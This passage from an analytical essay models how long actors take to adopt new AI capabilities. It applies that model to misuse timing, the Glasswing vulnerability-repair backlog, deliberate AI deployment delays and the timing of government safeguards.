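| Average further wait halved to 12 months | 1.1 | 9 | 28 | 63 |
| Fixed delay raised to 3 months | 3.2 | 20 | 57 | 127 |
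| 1,000 actors instead of 100 | 1.0 | 18 | 56 | 181 |

Halving the further wait makes the typical actor adopt more than eight months earlier, but the first actor only about four days earlier. Adding two months to the fixed delay makes everyone adopt two months later, which matters a great deal for the first actor and very little for the last.

With many independent actors, somebody will probably be ready, or nearly ready, when the capability appears. The general formula T = max(D, s + A) + m then reduces to

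T for the first adopter ≈ D + m

Here m is the shortest minimum friction among the actors, not the average. Surveys of how long ordinary firms take to adopt AI are therefore almost no help in estimating when the first actor will start. In the example, each actor has only a 4% chance of starting within two months, but there is a 98% chance that at least one of the 100 does.

For job losses across an industry, the median is a reasonable starting point if the forecaster counts workers instead of firms. If one company employs half the workers, its decision matters more than those of a hundred small competitors. For protection, the right-hand columns are more relevant. It takes 55 months for 90 of 100 defenders to be ready, and another 70 for the last ten.

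Risks inside an AI company can start on the capability date, possibly before the public knows that the system exists.

### Few actors, shared obstacles and missing materials

The 1.2-month figure holds if 100 actors are both able and willing to do harm. With ten actors, the first takes 3.4 months on average. With three, it takes nine months, and with one, 25. Halving the number of actors delays the first date as much as doubling their average further wait, so misuse forecasters should put as much effort into counting actors as into estimating their delays.

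The actors may also face the same obstacle. Suppose half of the 24-month wait comes from something that holds everyone up, such as a lack of access to a model, and the other half varies independently between actors. If both halves are exponential with a mean of 12 months, an individual actor still takes 25 months on average. But the first actor now takes about 13 months instead of 1.2, and the last takes 75 instead of 125. A large number of actors therefore gives little reason to expect early misuse if one obstacle can stop all of them.

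AI may also supply only part of what an actor needs. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that risk models should trace how a capability leads to harm instead of measuring the capability alone. One method it discusses is the fault tree, which joins events with AND gates, where every event has to happen, and OR gates, where any one is enough.

With dates in place of events, an AND gate gives the latest date and an OR gate gives the earliest. An actor who needs the AI capability, other skills and some materials has to wait for the last of the three, while society faces the harm as soon as any one actor has them all:

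date of first harm = earliest, over all actors, of [max(capability, skills, materials) + m]

The same AI capability can be urgent in one field and nearly harmless in another, depending on whether anyone already has the other things needed to cause harm. Harm can follow almost immediately if somebody has had the skills and materials for years and lacks only the AI, but it doesn't happen if nobody can get the materials, however good the AI is.

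Actors are also less likely to start very early if they need skills that take several steps to acquire. Suppose each of the 100 actors needs the fixed month and then four separate stages that AI doesn't speed up, averaging six months each. The average actor still takes 25 months, but the first takes about 5.5 months instead of 1.2.

Jackson and colleagues warn that classical risk assessment assumes engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail, which is hard to do for general-purpose AI. A forecaster who leaves out a possible route to harm will put the date of the first harm too late.

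### Attackers and defenders in software security

Software security has unusually detailed figures on how slowly defenders can move. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was very good at finding security flaws, so that they could repair their software. Anthropic also used its models to search open-source software for flaws, which it reported to the maintainers.

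By the count of Patrick Garrity, of the security firm VulnCheck, Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed on 2 November, and Anthropic had reported 4,866 more that the ledger did not list as fixed (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). About 4% of the reported flaws therefore had a recorded fix after seven months. The ledger had gained only 15 fixes since early September, while Anthropic's total findings had grown by nearly 12,000 (VulnCheck, 2026, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*).

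The true repair rate is probably higher than 4%. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noted that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched findings in September, while the ledger showed 202. Anthropic updates the ledger rarely and in bulk. Many of the reports are also recent. In September the ledger listed 2,096 flaws as reported but not fixed, so at least 2,770 of the 4,866 reached that status later. Their maintainers may have had less than two months to act.

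The ledger also leaves out some of the fastest defenders. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of VulnCheck's analysis, points out that the ledger covers only open-source software, not the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Large companies with paid security teams seem to have shortened their delays considerably, but that doesn't help people who rely on small open-source projects.

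The slow step in fixing software flaws now comes after they are found. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in an academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. By October, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had manually reviewed only about 6,000, because it didn't have enough people to check them. Maintainers then have to check the flaws themselves, write a fix and release it, and users have to install it. Each step needs the result of the one before, so the total delay is the sum of their durations.

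Some of that work goes into false alarms. Poireault reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had assessed or begun to assess, 19 were not security flaws and six were minor. Anthropic has also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything in bulk, so some of the 4,866 may need no repair. The backlog is therefore better evidence that checking is slow than that thousands of serious flaws remain open to attack.

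There is much less evidence about attackers, who don't publish records of what they do. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws whose discovery it could credit to Anthropic. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show how soon attackers adopt new AI capabilities, because the 442 would not include flaws that attackers found with their own AI tools.

The main argument that attackers will be faster is that one attacker needs only one usable flaw and no approval from a maintainer, while defenders have to deal with many flaws across many organisations. This is a good reason to expect the first attacker to start before the last defender finishes, but it is not a measurement of the attacker's m.

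### A head start for defenders

Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview to try to let defenders start first. The 100-actor example can show how much this might achieve. Suppose defenders get the model today and 100 possible attackers get something comparable later. As before, everyone needs the fixed month, and attackers then wait another 24 months on average. The table gives the average share of defenders who are ready when the first attacker starts.

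| Head start | Defenders' further wait averages 24 months | Defenders' further wait averages 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 8% |
| 6 months | 23% | 88% |
| 12 months | 40% | 98% |
| 24 months | 64% | Almost 100% |

A six-month head start helps fast defenders a lot but leaves more than three quarters of slow defenders unprotected. Even two years would not be enough for the slow ones. Paying people to check reports and write repairs may therefore do more good than holding the model back for longer.

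Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, reports that in October 2026 Anthropic merged Glasswing and another access programme into three tiers to reach more defenders. Wider access helps defenders who were still waiting for the model, but it does little for maintainers who already have more reports than they have time to handle.

The developer doesn't fully control the length of the head start. Attackers get the capability when the developer releases the model generally, another company releases a comparable one, or somebody steals it, whichever comes first. If Anthropic planned to hold a model back for 24 months but a competitor released an equally capable one after six, defenders would get a six-month head start. The news site Security Affairs quotes Anthropic's warning that many AI companies would soon develop models as capable as Mythos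 Preview.

### How much of a deliberate delay gets through

A company can also delay its own use of a model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that AI companies need to slow down, though he thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable. He proposes a legal waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company can use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

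Such a rule creates a minimum friction where there was almost none. How firm that minimum is depends on the rule's details. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), the waiting period starts when the company files a digital fingerprint of the exact model with an auditor. Until the period ends, the company may use that version only for safety testing. It may keep training the model, partly because a ban on training would encourage companies to submit fewer versions for testing.

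Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns general patterns from a very large amount of data. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates for both measures from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same project's model to estimate how the waiting period would affect when superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives.

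| Deliberate delay | Estimated postponement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks before one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities: 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14 days before research use of each new model | Full automation of AI research: about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14 days before research use of each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work: about 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14 days before research use of each new model | Superintelligence: 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
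| 60 days before research use of each new model | Superintelligence: 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only about 6% of its length. Lifland attributes this to research and development continuing during the delay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) likewise describes a delay to pretraining, not to all of Anthropic's research. Staff can keep improving existing models and looking for better training methods, then use what they learn when the run begins.

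The loss can be so small because the company keeps doing research at its old speed during the delay and misses only the speedup. Suppose the new model would make the company's research 6% faster. If the model arrives 42 days late, the company loses about 2.5 days of research (6% of 42 days).

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) describe the same problem with a broader limit in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Larsen and colleagues reply that companies could still improve models after pretraining, and would accumulate better pretraining algorithms that they could use to catch up quickly once the limit ended. Larsen and colleagues still support the limit because even a temporary delay provides time, but they would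 also restrict research on pretraining algorithms.

The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies to every new model, and each model helps to build the next, so the lost time accumulates. But research continues during these waits too, using the best model already in service, which Gould and Bostock note is only slightly behind. If research had to stop completely during ten 60-day waits, the total delay would be 600 days instead of 126.

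These are medians from one model of a process nobody has observed. Gould and Bostock's results are not an independent check on Lifland's because they rely on the same model. Lifland thinks the estimate for the training delay is slightly too low. The waiting-period figures assume that the wait applies throughout the period of rapid AI progress, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment.

Competition can reduce the effect further. The first dangerous system arrives when the fastest developer builds it, so if a company with a one-month lead delays itself by six weeks, the arrival date moves by at most one month. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's view that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Such short leads are an argument for a common rule. Lifland goes further and argues that a slowdown long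 enough to make the risk very small would probably need an international agreement.

A delay can be worthwhile even if it hardly changes when dangerous capabilities arrive. Amodei's stated reasons were to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend, and the security of its weights, the numbers someone would need to copy it. A model can't be stolen before it exists, so if Anthropic needs six more weeks to secure its computers, starting the training run six weeks later may remove the whole period in which the new model would have been poorly protected. The risk of that particular model being stolen could then begin a full six weeks later.

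### Capability or deployment as the trigger for policy

Governments also take time to act, so it matters which event prompts them to start. Sarma and colleagues argue that safety and security measures should respond to demonstrated capabilities, not to widespread deployment. They give the example of a model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen, which is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody can buy it.

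Suppose a safeguard takes 12 months to put in place, and the 100 actors have the delays in the original example. The table shows how long the first misuser could act before the safeguard is in place.

| Government begins work | Safeguard ready, months after capability date | Months of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| When half the actors use the capability | 30 | 28 |
| On the capability date | 12 | 11 |
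| 11 months before the capability date | 1 | 0 |

If the government acts when a capability appears instead of waiting for widespread use, it removes 17 months of exposure, but 11 months remain. To remove those, it has to act on a forecast. Sarma and colleagues recommend planning security measures around the shorter of the plausible timelines. They also want evaluators to test models before release, which requires technical skill and access to unreleased systems.

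The opposing argument is that acting too early has drawbacks that are easy to overlook, and that a vivid enough catastrophe can seem to justify almost any precaution. Sarma and colleagues point out that complying with rules is easier for large companies than for start-ups, and that barriers to open-source development could concentrate power in a few laboratories. They add that badly designed limits could stop defenders from using AI, and that nobody can count the research that people abandon because of restrictions.

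An example with invented figures shows how to compare the two kinds of error. A restriction costs $10 million a month and, once the capability exists, prevents an average of $20 million a month in harm, for a net gain of $10 million a month. If the government imposes it five years too early, it wastes $600 million, which takes another five years of useful operation to recover. If the restriction instead prevents an average of $500 million a month in harm, it recovers the same loss in less than six weeks. Acting too early is therefore much easier to justify for catastrophic harms that are reasonably likely than for modest ones.

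A government can reduce the conflict by preparing early and imposing restrictions later. Hiring evaluators, agreeing on how to test models and drafting emergency powers belong in A. Most of this work is useful whenever the capability arrives, and it burdens AI companies much less than restrictions do. The government can then wait for evidence of the capability before restricting companies or users, as long as the remaining steps are quick.

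That evidence will rarely be as clear as a date in a formula. Sarma and colleagues advise against letting indicators trigger an automatic response, because thresholds are hard to specify in advance and experts disagree about what it means when a model crosses one. A test result should therefore prompt a quick review of who could use the capability and what they still lack.

Sarma and colleagues would let governments wait for observed effects on employment, wages and productivity before responding to job losses. These effects depend on many adopters, so there is usually more time to respond. But retraining schemes and unemployment insurance can take years to set up, and Sarma and colleagues want that groundwork done in advance. In the 100-actor example, if a government starts work on a programme that takes two years to set up when 10% of employers have adopted the AI, about two thirds will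 have adopted it by the time the programme opens.
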